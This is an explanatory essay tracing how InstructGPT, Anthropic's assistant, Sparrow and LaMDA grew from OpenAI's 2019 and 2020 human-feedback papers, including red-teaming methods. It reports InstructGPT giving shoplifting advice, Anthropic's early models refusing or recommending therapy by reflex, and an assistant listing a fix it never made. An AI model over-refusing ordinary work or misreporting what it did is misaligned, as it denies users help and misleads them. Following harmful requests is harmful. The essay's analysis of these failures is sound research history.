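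Other research groups had trained models to follow instructions without human preferences, by rewording public datasets as instructions. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two such collections, FLAN and T0. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the resulting models 78% and 79% of the time, respectively. The researchers mainly attributed this to the public datasets' emphasis on tasks a program can score, such as classification and short questions, which made up only about 18% of customer requests.

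InstructGPT also made things up less often. On tasks where the answer should use only information from the prompt, such as summarizing, it added invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The evidence from the TruthfulQA benchmark is weaker. Ouyang and colleagues wrote in the first version of their paper that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, but in the version published at NeurIPS they wrote only that it did so more often.

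Reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model used less than 2% of the computation that had gone into pretraining GPT-3. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) suggested that the training mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. This fits InstructGPT's ability to follow instructions in French and answer questions about computer code, although both were rare in its fine-tuning data. When asked in Swedish for a story about a frog, it wrote one, but mostly in English.

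Some of InstructGPT's faults came from the feedback. When a user asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it answered that nobody could accurately predict the result and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspected it hedged because they had told labelers to reward answers that admit uncertainty. InstructGPT also explained at length why it might be important to eat socks after meditating, probably because few training prompts contained a false assumption.

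Putting helpfulness first in training had more serious effects, because it made InstructGPT better at following harmful requests as well as harmless ones. When a user asked how to steal from a grocery store, GPT-3 only listed other questions, but InstructGPT gave advice. When told to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction it was about as toxic as GPT-3, and when told to be offensive it was much more toxic.

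### Whose preferences

Ouyang and colleagues were careful not to claim that InstructGPT had learned human values in general. Its labelers were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia. Among the 19 who answered a survey, about three quarters were under 35, nearly 90% had a university degree, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each.

The labelers followed instructions from OpenAI's researchers, who also settled difficult cases, so their choices didn't reflect only their own tastes. Customers also had an influence because they wrote most of the prompts. For much of the project, OpenAI chose its customers from a waiting list that had begun with its own employees, so early customers came largely from the company's own circles. Customers' interests can also differ from those of the people who use their products. A company might want a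 chatbot that keeps people talking as long as possible, for example, and the labelers couldn't know what a prompt was for.

To check whether InstructGPT had just learned to please its own labelers, the researchers hired a second group who had supplied none of the training data. These held-out labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original ones. This partly addresses nostalgebraist's objection that labelers were judging models they had helped to train. The new labelers also hadn't been selected by the screening test, so the result didn't depend on that selection. But they came from the same two hiring companies, so the result is little evidence of what people with very different backgrounds would prefer.

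It also can't show what the model should do when people disagree. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that following the average preference may be wrong for text that mainly affects a minority group, whose preferences might deserve more weight. They suggested future models could adapt to different groups' preferences, but noted that someone would still have to choose the groups.

### From InstructGPT to ChatGPT

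OpenAI made InstructGPT the default model for its customers in January 2022, the first time it had used its alignment research in a product. According to an OpenAI footnote, the released models were trained on the same human feedback as the models in the paper, but with a slightly different method.

OpenAI (2022) introduced ChatGPT in November 2022 and said it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with small changes to data collection. Trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT data. Trainers also ranked alternative replies, and OpenAI repeated the reward modelling and PPO several times. OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT was often too wordy, which it attributed to overoptimization and trainers' preference for longer answers, citing the 2020 summarization paper.

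## What Anthropic's assistant and Sparrow added

InstructGPT was trained to put helpfulness first, and it followed both harmful and harmless requests better than GPT-3 did. Anthropic and DeepMind both collected judgements about harm separately from those about helpfulness. Anthropic let its workers decide what counted as harmful, while DeepMind wrote a list of rules and asked its workers about one rule at a time.

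### A prompt in place of demonstrations

At Anthropic, Askell and colleagues started by defining an aligned AI system as one that is helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful assistant attempts the task, asks for any details it needs and suggests a better approach when a request is ill-informed, such as one to build a website in assembly language. An honest assistant gives accurate information and is right 80% of the time when it claims to be 80% confident. A harmless assistant isn't offensive and politely refuses to help with dangerous acts. Askell and colleagues acknowledged that these aims can conflict and that all three are partly subjective.

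To get this behaviour without further training, they wrote a prompt of about 4,600 words. It contains 14 invented conversations in which an assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate. A language model given these conversations first will usually continue in the same manner. Two of the researchers wrote the prompt without much planning, before they had any tests to tune it on. None of the conversations shows the assistant refusing a harmful request, yet the prompted models often avoided harmful behaviour.

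A long prompt takes up part of the limited text a model can process at once and adds computation to every reply. Fine-tuning the model on the 14 conversations would avoid this, but that is very little data, and fine-tuning on a text has a different effect from putting it in the prompt. Askell and colleagues illustrated the difference with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with the list in its prompt predicts 64 next, while a model fine-tuned on the list doesn't predict 64 straight away, although it soon picks up the pattern if somebody starts counting.

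Their solution was context distillation, which trains a model to behave as if the prompt were there. It minimizes

loss = KL(p₀(X|C) ‖ p_θ(X)).

C is the prompt, and X is ordinary text from a large collection. p₀ is the original model, which is given the prompt followed by the text, and p_θ is the model being trained, which is given only the text. At each token, training moves p_θ's probabilities towards those of p₀. Because X can be almost any text, there is plenty of training data even though the prompt is short.

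For the 2022 assistant, Bai and colleagues took half of this text from the pretraining data and half from Stack Exchange, presenting each question as a user's message and a top-rated answer as the assistant's reply. They ran the prompted 52-billion-parameter model over the text once and saved its probabilities for the 50 most likely tokens at each position, along with the combined probability of all other tokens. They then trained models of every size to match these 51 probabilities, using 350 million tokens in total.

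Context distillation gave Bai and colleagues a starting model that answers requests instead of continuing them, as demonstrations had done for InstructGPT. They considered distillation much closer to prompting than to supervised training, and described their fine-tuning as purely reinforcement learning.

In head-to-head conversations, workers preferred the model with the full prompt to the distilled one about 53% of the time. But the distilled model only had to be good enough to produce replies worth comparing. Askell and colleagues didn't expect prompting to go much further by itself, since it may teach a model only to imitate the examples. An assistant imitating a capable human helper might offer to book a flight, for instance, even though it can't.

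### Two tasks for the workers

Bai and colleagues gave their crowdworkers two tasks. In the helpfulness task, workers asked for help with anything that could be done in text and chose the more helpful and honest of two replies. In the harmlessness task, also called red teaming, they tried to make the assistant misbehave, for example by helping to plan a bank robbery or by using offensive language. They chose the more harmful reply, and the conversation continued from it. Bai and colleagues then trained the preference model to score the less harmful reply higher.

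| Source of the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Context-distilled model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Best-of-n, usually with n = 16 | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Models updated about weekly | 22,000 | 0 |

Anthropic had workers choose the more harmful reply because it was also studying how its models could be attacked. Workers could explore a weakness more fully if each turn led further into it. In early trials, some workers had also been confused when asked to provoke bad behaviour and then pick the less harmful reply.

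Bai and colleagues wanted more requests to use in reinforcement learning, so they showed a large language model about ten good requests written by people and had it write more. The policy trained on about 137,000 requests from the workers' conversations and 369,000 written by the model. The policy learned about equally fast from either kind.

### Why each kind of data misleads on the other

A preference model trained only on helpfulness did much worse than chance on the harmlessness comparisons. Random choices would be right half the time, so the model must have learned something that made it favor the more harmful reply. Suppose a user asks for a plan to rob a bank, and one reply provides it while the other declines. In the helpfulness data, the reply that does what the user asked usually wins, so the model gives the plan the higher score.

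A preference model trained only on harmlessness had probably learned to prefer cautious replies, which is poor guidance when somebody wants help with a cover letter.

Mixing the data resolved most of this. Bai and colleagues trained preference models on 42,000 comparisons each, varying the share of helpfulness data from none to all in steps of 10%. Models trained on a mixture did well on both kinds of test. The researchers suggested that such a model in effect first classifies the request, then applies the appropriate standard.

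Larger models coped better with an unbalanced mixture. The researchers also tried giving the harmlessness comparisons more weight in the loss:

total loss = helpfulness loss + λ × harmlessness loss.

Raising λ from 1 to 10 lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in the 13-million-parameter model, but by only 1.5% in the 52-billion-parameter one. This may be because, as the researchers suggest, the larger models were better at telling harmful requests from reasonable ones.

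The finished assistants still showed some conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. Workers found the assistant trained only for helpfulness far easier to provoke into harmful behaviour than the one trained for both. But when they judged helpfulness alone, they preferred the helpfulness-only version.

### The assistant that recommended therapy

Earlier in the project, many of Anthropic's models gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive. They might tell a user who expressed any displeasure to seek professional help. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had optimized these models too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness.

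Harmlessness is easier to learn than helpfulness. A policy can score very well on harmful requests by learning to recognize them and answering "I can't answer that." There is no equally simple way to score well at writing an essay or fixing a program. When the researchers tracked one policy's scores on each type of request, its harmlessness scores had risen to the top of the range found in the comparison data, while its helpfulness scores were still well inside that range.

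Their data collection method made this worse. Bai and colleagues wanted the assistant to act as a "hostage negotiator", explaining why a request is harmful and perhaps persuading the user to drop it. But each red-teaming conversation continued from the more harmful reply, so after the first turn the preference model saw almost no examples of conversations going well. It learned what to avoid but not what a very good answer to a harmful request looks like.

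They partly fixed the problem by raising the share of helpfulness requests in reinforcement learning. For future work, they planned to have workers choose the best reply even when the workers were trying to provoke a bad one, and they recommended that other developers do the same.

This failure differs from the "pls halp" summaries of 2020, which came from a reward model whose predictions had become wrong. Here, the flat refusal probably was the less harmful of the two replies, and the workers would have agreed. The problem was the range of replies they had to choose from and the balance between the two aims.

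### Skills lost and gained

OpenAI had found that reinforcement learning made InstructGPT worse on some public tests, and had mixed pretraining text into the training to limit the damage. Bai and colleagues did not do this. They tested their assistants on seven sets of questions covering general knowledge, science, common sense and predicting how a text continues.

The small models lost ability, in some cases severely. The assistants with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better than the models they came from when the prompt contained no worked examples, and about as well when it included some. TriviaQA was the only exception among the seven tests. Anthropic's researchers called these gains an "alignment bonus" and warned that experiments on small models alone could lead to the wrong conclusion.

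The largest InstructGPT had 175 billion parameters and its scores still fell, so size doesn't explain why the two laboratories' results differ. The choice of tests may partly explain it. PPO alone lowered InstructGPT's scores most on reading comprehension and translation, where a model has to write the answer itself. Most of Anthropic's tests were multiple choice and listed the options in the prompt, which Bai and colleagues found helped large models and hurt small ones. But on HellaSwag, which both laboratories used, InstructGPT's score fell by about four points with PPO alone, while Anthropic's larger assistants improved. The training data and the tests' exact format also differed, so the published results aren't enough to explain the difference.

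Anthropic also tried the training on models already specialized in Python. The conversations contained hardly any programming, but the larger models then solved modestly more problems on HumanEval, a test in which a model completes short functions. Prompting the original programming model with a couple of examples worked slightly better.

Bai and colleagues also trained preference models on both Anthropic's conversations and OpenAI's 2020 summary comparisons. The large models did as well on each task as models trained on that task alone. Judging summaries therefore didn't conflict with judging helpfulness the way judging harmlessness did.

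The researchers set a harder standard, which their assistants didn't meet. If a model follows instructions, a plain request should get as good an answer from it as a prompt full of worked examples gets from a model without the assistant training. On TruthfulQA, that training closed a little less than half of the gap between plain requests and prompts with worked examples.

### What weekly updating changed

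In Anthropic's first tests, workers clearly preferred the assistants trained with weekly updates to earlier ones. But the updated assistants were also trained with about 20% more comparisons and better settings, so the researchers ran the controlled test with equal amounts of data. The assistant trained partly on newer comparisons won that test too. Both assistants in it learned only from helpfulness comparisons, so it doesn't show whether fresh data would have helped with harmlessness.

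As the assistants improved, choosing between their replies became harder. The final preference model predicted workers' choices 74% of the time for replies from the initial model, 70% for replies chosen by best-of-n and 67% for those from the weekly models. The workers' ratings also improved less than the preference models predicted.

### Against professional writers

Bai and colleagues hired professional writers through Upwork to compose conversations with an ideal assistant. For each conversation, they removed the writer's last reply and generated 17 alternatives with their own model. They took the one that the preference model ranked in the middle, to avoid showing only the best. Crowdworkers then preferred the assistant's reply to the writer's about 57% of the time. (Another part of the paper gives 56%.)

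The researchers urged caution about this result. Many of the writers' requests were "softball questions", broad and easy to answer, and few resembled what a person would need from an assistant. People who had spent hundreds of hours with the models could easily have thought of harder requests. The results were also somewhat inconsistent. Workers preferred the helpfulness-only assistant to the writers 51% of the time, although it had beaten the assistant trained for both aims in other tests of helpfulness.

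The assistant made some obvious mistakes, such as insisting that five is greater than seven, but a worker could easily miss others. It properly corrected a short text about a shopping trip, but its list of the errors it had fixed included one, "shop/shoppe", that wasn't in the text. It also gave a fluent history of the word "gaol" with small errors that most readers would need a reference book to find. Bai and colleagues concluded that human feedback stops penalizing errors once they become this subtle, and that it may be the wrong way to teach honesty.

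### Sparrow's rules

DeepMind built Sparrow from its Chinchilla language model and, like Anthropic, used a written prompt to make the model act as an assistant. Glaese and colleagues then broke good conduct down into 23 rules, each a short sentence in plain English. DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022) gives as examples the rules against threats and against hateful or insulting comments. Other rules covered possibly harmful advice and barred Sparrow from pretending to be human. The researchers based the rules on earlier studies of harmful language and on advice from experts.

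The rules changed what people had to judge. Anthropic's workers compared two replies and looked for any kind of harm. DeepMind gave a participant one rule and asked them to trick Sparrow into breaking it in conversation. People then judged whether Sparrow had broken the rule. This adversarial probing gave the researchers examples of violations that would be rare in ordinary conversation and showed which rules Sparrow broke most easily.

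The rule model, trained on these judgements, takes the conversation and the text of a rule as input and estimates whether Sparrow's reply breaks that rule. A single network can therefore handle every rule, and what it learns from one can help with another. Glaese and colleagues found that this used the data more efficiently.

Sparrow's separate preference model was trained on people's choices of the best reply, much as in the 2020 paper. During reinforcement learning, Sparrow's reward added the preference score to the average of the rule model's scores across the rules. The preference score encouraged useful replies, and the rule scores lowered the reward for replies that seemed to break a rule.

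Sparrow's use of two reward models is the clearest change to the reward in any of the six systems. Anthropic trained one preference model on both helpfulness and harmlessness data, so a single score combined how helpful and how harmful a reply was. With two models, DeepMind could adjust the balance between usefulness and rules without collecting new comparisons.

### Evidence from the web

Sparrow's use of evidence came largely from GopherCite, an earlier DeepMind system that Menick and colleagues described in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022). GopherCite writes its quotations in a special format, so a program can confirm that each one appears word for word in the source. People then judge whether the quotation supports the answer, which a program can't easily do.

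The researchers trained a reward model on those human judgements. They used it to choose the best of several answers and as the reward for reinforcement learning, and both uses brought large improvements. GopherCite can also decline to answer when even the best answer's score is low, which suggests that the answer is poorly supported.

WebGPT had already used quotations to make answers easier to judge, but it browsed the web through many commands. Sparrow's method is simpler. The model writes a search query, a program sends it to Google and adds a passage from the results to the conversation, and the model reads the passage before replying. Users see the passage beside the reply.

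Sparrow's training also had to cover when a search was worthwhile, since some replies, such as greetings, don't need a source. The preference model learned this from labelers' choices between replies with and without evidence.

### How well Sparrow did

On factual questions, participants judged that Sparrow gave a plausible answer and supported it with evidence 78% of the time, which DeepMind described as a big improvement over its baseline models. As with WebGPT, people checked an answer against the passage shown to them, and the passage could be wrong, so the figure doesn't measure how many answers were true. Sparrow sometimes still invented facts and strayed off topic.

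When participants tried to trick Sparrow into breaking a rule, it did so 8% of the time. The original dialogue model, before training on human feedback, did so roughly three times as often. The rate was presumably lower in ordinary use, but an attacker with more time or skill than a study participant might have succeeded more often. People also preferred Sparrow's replies to those of the baseline models, so it didn't follow the rules simply by being less useful.

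The results on bias were worse. Glaese and colleagues tested whether the model fell back on stereotypes, for example by assuming that a person in a certain job must be a man. Training sometimes increased this bias, partly because the trained model was less likely to answer "I don't know." When a question doesn't contain enough information to answer, a model that guesses more will also tend to give more stereotyped answers.

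Sparrow's rules included one against stereotypes, but it applied to individual replies. A model that calls doctors "he" in nearly every conversation is biased, even if each use is unobjectionable on its own. The labelers and the rule model could not detect this kind of bias because they judged only one conversation at a time.

Anthropic's preference data had the same limitation. Bai and colleagues found that their assistant wrote more positively about every racial and religious group than the plain language model did, but they couldn't tell whether the differences between groups had shrunk. The assistant's gender biases closely followed those of the language model it came from.

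### Common sense or written rules

Anthropic let the workers judge what was "harmful", an approach that can cover harms nobody thought to list and needs no advance agreement on the limits. There is some evidence that the workers' common sense was close to the researchers'. Anthropic's staff wrote about 200 test comparisons to represent helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and the preference model chose the intended reply 86% of the time. Bai and colleagues cite a result from Google's researchers that people averaged 75% on the same test.

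An undefined standard is hard to inspect or correct. If a worker marks a reply as the more harmful one, the data doesn't record whether the problem was an insult, dangerous advice or a false claim to be a doctor. When the assistant began recommending therapy to everyone, the researchers could separate helpfulness from harmlessness but could not tell which idea of harm it was applying too broadly.

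Written rules make this easier. A labeler answers a narrow question, a researcher can see which rule is failing, and a developer can add a new one. But rules cover only what their writers thought of. They also don't prevent refusals, since a system that never answers breaks none of DeepMind's example rules. Sparrow depended on its preference score to stay useful, just as Anthropic's assistant depended on its helpfulness data.

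Anthropic also tested a way to detect harmful requests with almost no definition of harm. Bai and colleagues measured how far a request's internal representation in the language model lay from those of ordinary, helpful requests. Given one harmful and one ordinary request, the best version picked out the harmful one about 85% of the time without having seen any harmful examples. With ten examples, the figure for the largest model rose to about 94%. The method can't tell a dangerous request from one that is only unusual, so it works better as a filter than as a reward.

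Nobody has tested the two approaches on the same model with the same labelers. The published results can't replace such a test, because DeepMind counted broken rules while Anthropic asked which of two assistants was less harmful. Sparrow's 8% therefore doesn't show whether it was safer than Anthropic's assistant.

My own reading aside, both teams thought that other people should help to set the standard.

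## How strong the case for a common ancestor is

By September 2022, three laboratories had trained assistants with some version of the preference fine-tuning loop OpenAI first tried on stories and summaries. Calling the two OpenAI papers the assistants' common ancestor could mean that the papers came first, that the later teams worked from them, or that the laboratories would have built different assistants without them. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others.

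The table compares the other five systems with the 2020 paper because that paper has all seven main parts, while the 2019 paper lacks two.

| Part | 2020 paper | 2019 paper | WebGPT | InstructGPT | Anthropic's assistant | Sparrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Better of two | Altered: best of four | Altered: ties allowed | Altered: rankings of four to nine | Altered: workers pick the worse reply in the harm task | Altered: best of several, plus rule judgements |
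| Reward model loss | Gap between two scores | Unchanged, but with four options | Altered: a tie is half a win | Altered: averaged over each ranking | Unchanged | Altered: extra terms and a separate rule model |
| Supervised start | Imitates Reddit summaries | Absent from the main summarizer | Unchanged: imitates labelers | Unchanged: imitates labelers | Absent: a distilled prompt instead | Altered: imitates replies people approved |
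| KL penalty | Subtracted from the reward | Unchanged | Absent from the best version | Unchanged | Unchanged, but very weak | Altered: part of the training loss |
| PPO | Trains the policy | Unchanged apart from the value network | Absent from the best version | Altered: pretraining text mixed in | Unchanged | Absent: A2C instead |
| Best-of-n | Tested only | Absent | Altered: picks the final answer | Absent | Altered: supplies replies for workers to compare | Altered: picks the final reply |
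| Repeated collection | Irregular batches | Altered: during training | Unchanged | Unchanged | Altered: roughly weekly | Unchanged |

Every team trained a network to predict people's choices, but no part stayed exactly the same in all six systems. The similarities are also weak evidence of a common ancestor by themselves, because many of these parts solve problems that any team would have run into. For example, a group that trains a language model on a learned reward will soon see it write gibberish and will look for a way to keep it close to ordinary text.

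### Whether the papers came first

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats the 2019 paper as the earliest use of the method on language models. Lambert finds striking similarities between that paper and current practice, and credits it with formalizing much of the field's vocabulary, including reward models and KL distances. The credit for vocabulary is a little generous, because in Lambert's own history, other researchers had already proposed reward models as a way to study alignment, and Jaques and colleagues had used a KL penalty on chatbots.

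Ziegler and colleagues listed several predecessors. One group had used human evaluations as rewards for a translation system in 2018. Another had learned rewards from people to improve a chatbot, but adapted those rewards for use with supervised learning. Böhm and colleagues published their summarizer in the same month as the 2019 paper. Ziegler and colleagues were therefore first only in combining a large pretrained model, a reward model fitted to explicit comparisons, reinforcement learning over every token and a KL penalty.

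### What the later teams said they borrowed

The later teams openly credited the earlier work. Ouyang and colleagues write that InstructGPT's method "follows that of" the 2019 and 2020 papers. They cite the 2020 paper again for the PPO stage and for working closely with labelers.

WebGPT, by Nakano and colleagues, cites the 2020 paper for using human feedback to optimize answers directly, for the scale of the reward model's scores, and for PPO. It also cites that paper for the view that imitating demonstrations is unlikely to take a model far beyond human performance. It doesn't cite the 2019 paper.

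Outside OpenAI, Bai and colleagues say their reinforcement learning follows "the approach outlined in" the 2020 paper, which they also cite for the KL penalty. Glaese and colleagues say they followed the same paper in repeatedly collecting judgements of improved models and retraining on those judgements. They also cite it for the preference model's scores, alongside DeepMind's GopherCite and Arpad Elo's book on chess ratings.

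These teams cite the 2020 paper at the particular steps they took from it, which is stronger evidence of influence than a courtesy citation. All four later systems therefore descend directly from that paper. They descend from the 2019 paper mostly through the 2020 one, although Ouyang and colleagues also name the earlier paper.

The 2020 paper had more than one ancestor. In their introduction, Stiennon and colleagues say they follow both the 2019 paper and the summarizer by Böhm and colleagues from Darmstadt. They describe their work as most similar to the 2019 paper, and their procedure as a version of that paper's, adapted to batches.

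### People who moved between the projects

Six of the 2020 paper's nine authors had also worked on the 2019 paper. Each of the four later systems has at least one author who worked on the 2019 or 2020 paper.

| Later system | Number of authors | Also on the 2019 paper | Also on the 2020 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 18 | Jeff Wu | Jeff Wu, Long Ouyang |
| InstructGPT | 20 | Jeff Wu, Paul Christiano | Jeff Wu, Long Ouyang, Ryan Lowe, Paul Christiano |
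| Anthropic's assistant | 31 | Dario Amodei, Tom Brown | Dario Amodei |
| Sparrow | 34 | Geoffrey Irving | None |

Author lists leave out some of the connections. In WebGPT's acknowledgements, Nakano and colleagues thank Christiano and Beth Barnes for suggesting the project, and Amodei for suggesting that they work on factual errors in language models. They also thank Daniel Ziegler, the first author of the 2019 paper, for comments on drafts. Wu made key contributions to WebGPT's code.

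Anthropic had a second link to OpenAI through Amanda Askell, who co-wrote the papers on both InstructGPT and Anthropic's assistant. She worked on InstructGPT at OpenAI and had moved to Anthropic by the time its paper came out. Anthropic's team therefore included people who had worked on the 2019 paper, the 2020 paper and InstructGPT.

The link to Sparrow is weaker. Irving is the last author, a place that often goes to a project's senior researcher, but the paper doesn't record which ideas he brought with him. DeepMind also already knew the basic method, because it had developed the 2017 version with OpenAI. Jan Leike co-wrote the 2017 paper and later co-led the InstructGPT team, so even InstructGPT had a connection to the older work that was separate from the papers on stories and summaries.

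### Code and data

Nobody could have trained an assistant directly with the material OpenAI released alongside the two papers. The 2019 code covered only offline collection and worked only with a 124-million-parameter GPT-2, about a sixth of the size of the model in the main experiments. The inference code that Stiennon and colleagues released with the 2020 paper could run their finished 1.3-billion-parameter models but couldn't train new ones.

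OpenAI's dataset of 64,832 comparisons was more useful to others. Anthropic's researchers used it in their experiments with preference models. Bai and colleagues wrote that the release had helped their work and that they hoped such releases would become standard practice, and they published their own helpfulness comparisons.

The summaries were a side experiment, however, and not part of the recipe for Anthropic's final assistant. They do show that Anthropic's researchers knew the 2020 work in detail. Bai and colleagues showed the same familiarity when they discussed their finding that reward rises with the square root of the KL divergence. They pointed out that a similar pattern could be seen in the 2020 paper's best-of-n results, although Stiennon and colleagues had not plotted them that way.

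### Choices with no obvious reason behind them

A shared arbitrary choice is stronger evidence of common descent than a shared choice that any sensible team would make. Scholars of old manuscripts use the same reasoning when they look for shared mistakes to work out which scribe copied from which. Two scribes can easily write the same correct word independently, but they are unlikely to make the same odd error.

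OpenAI and Anthropic both trained the reward model on each comparison only once, but this is weak evidence of a common ancestor because both had good reason to avoid overfitting.

The zero point of the reward is better evidence of a common ancestor. The 2020 paper and InstructGPT both set it at the average score of human-written examples, while the 2019 paper set it at the average score of the reference model's own outputs. The choice has almost no effect on what the policy learns. In the formula for the best policy, adding a constant c to every score multiplies every output's weight by the same factor, exp(c/β), which cancels out because the probabilities must sum to one. InstructGPT therefore matches the 2020 paper rather than the 2019 paper on a choice that nothing required.

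Ouyang and colleagues also initialized the value function from the reward model, as OpenAI had in 2020. This is weaker evidence of copying, because there are good reasons to do it anyway. This initialization was also one reason InstructGPT used a small reward model, since the large one was less stable and therefore less suitable as a value function.

Some of the wording carried over too. Nakano and colleagues introduce WebGPT's reinforcement learning with "Once again following" the 2020 paper, and say they added a KL penalty "to mitigate overoptimization of the reward model". Ouyang and colleagues use both phrases at the same points a few months later. This is unsurprising, because five people worked on both systems. The zero point, the value function and the shared phrases show that one group at OpenAI kept using its own method, but not that anyone else adopted it.

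The best evidence that one laboratory copied an arbitrary choice from another comes from Anthropic. Bai and colleagues used the preference model's score directly as the reward, and admitted that there was "no good reason" to do so. They followed earlier work, including the 2020 paper, and for simplicity didn't try anything else.

Using the raw score as the reward, unlike the choice of zero point, can change the policy. With the raw score, a one-point improvement counts equally whether the reply was terrible or already good. If the reward were log σ(r) instead, a rise in the score from −3 to −2 would add about 0.92 to the reward and a rise from 2 to 3 only about 0.08, so training would concentrate on the worst replies. Bai and colleagues suspected that punishing bad behaviour more heavily in some such way might work better, but they kept the raw score they had inherited.

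### Sparrow's mixed parentage

Sparrow is the hardest of the four to place. In some respects it looks more like the 2019 paper than the 2020 one. Labellers chose among four replies when search was involved, the preference model used a softmax over all the options, and training rescaled the rewards to a standard mean and spread. These similarities may reflect the influence of Irving, who worked on the 2019 paper but not the 2020 one.

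Each resemblance has a simpler explanation, though. Glaese and colleagues needed four replies to compare answers with and without evidence from the web. They rescaled the preference and rule scores before adding them because the two had different ranges. They used a running average to rescale them, whereas Ziegler and colleagues had measured the scores of the fixed reference model.

DeepMind's team added much that appears in neither OpenAI paper. They put a randomly chosen reply from another conversation into each comparison, to train the preference model to give off-topic answers lower scores. When labelers said that every reply was poor, training pushed the scores of all the replies below zero. During reinforcement learning, Sparrow generated both the user's messages and its own, and each acceptable message became part of the context for a later one. The team also prompted a language model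 to write hostile questions for Sparrow.

Sparrow had several sources, including the 2020 paper and GopherCite. Glaese and colleagues adapted its three goals from Anthropic's "helpful, honest and harmless", and their rules resemble the safety objectives Google had written for its own dialogue model, LaMDA.

### LaMDA took another route

*LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, January 2022) described a dialogue model with up to 137 billion parameters that Google trained on human judgements, without comparisons or reinforcement learning. The paper came out about two months before InstructGPT's.

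Crowdworkers talked to the model, and five others rated each reply, answering yes, no or maybe to separate questions about whether it made sense, was specific to the conversation and was interesting. A reply counted as having one of these qualities if at least three raters said yes. In another set of conversations, three people checked each reply against a list of safety objectives.

Thoppilan and colleagues then trained LaMDA to predict these ratings as well as to write replies. In use, it drafts several candidates, drops any whose predicted safety is too low and ranks the rest by

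3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting),

where each P is the predicted chance of a yes. The researchers chose the weights because they worked well. A reward model trained on comparisons doesn't need such weights, since labelers weigh the qualities against one another whenever they choose.

They also used the predicted ratings to filter 2.5 million turns of dialogue from the pretraining data down to 800,000, which they trained LaMDA to imitate. To make LaMDA more accurate, they had crowdworkers look up the claims in its replies and rewrite them, then trained it to do the same with a search system, a calculator and a translator.

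This worked fairly well. The largest model's replies made sense 92.3% of the time, and known sources supported 73.2% of its replies that made claims about the world. The model remained well below the crowdworkers on safety, and below them on accuracy when the crowdworkers could use the same search tools.

LaMDA shows that a leading laboratory could build a conversational system from human feedback without following OpenAI. Even so, its method includes something close to half of OpenAI's. Its predicted ratings serve as a reward model, and choosing the top-ranked candidate is a form of best-of-n, much as in WebGPT's best version. Meena, an earlier Google chatbot, ranked several candidate responses by probability and length. Thoppilan and colleagues kept the ranking step but based it on people's ratings. It therefore seems that more than one group would have thought of selecting outputs with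 a model of human judgement.

### Whether assistants would have turned out differently

By the end of 2019, other groups had most of what they needed to invent the method themselves. The 2017 paper, PPO and the KL penalty were all public, and the Darmstadt team had already trained a summarizer on a learned reward. Two of the 2020 paper's reviewers thought it contained little that was new. Someone else would probably have developed the method before long.

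Without OpenAI's earlier work, developers might not have trained assistants with reinforcement learning from human preferences so soon, or in this form. Google's LaMDA team had human ratings, a very large model and plenty of computing power at the start of 2022, and still chose supervised learning and ranking. No published test compares LaMDA with InstructGPT or Anthropic's assistant under the same conditions, so it is impossible to say how much this choice hurt LaMDA's performance. The closest evidence is DeepMind's comparison of prompted, supervised and reinforcement-learned versions of Sparrow. Reinforcement learning combined with best-of-n did best, both at pleasing people and at following the rules. That suggests reinforcement learning would have improved a LaMDA-style assistant somewhat, although the supervised versions of Sparrow also broke fewer rules than the prompted ones.

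Lambert recalls that after ChatGPT's release, many companies doubted they needed reinforcement learning from human feedback, and "instruction tuning is enough for alignment" became a common phrase. Instruction tuning here means supervised training on example answers. The doubt lasted longest among groups working in the open, which couldn't afford to spend $100,000 to $1 million on data. Lambert began building a team to work on the method shortly after the release, so this is a first-hand account of that period, though not of the years when OpenAI developed the method. It also comes from someone who has spent much of a career on it.

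If Lambert is right, many developers hesitated even after OpenAI published InstructGPT and released a very popular product trained in nearly the same way. Three laboratories probably would not have settled on such an expensive procedure by 2022 without the summarization results to encourage them.
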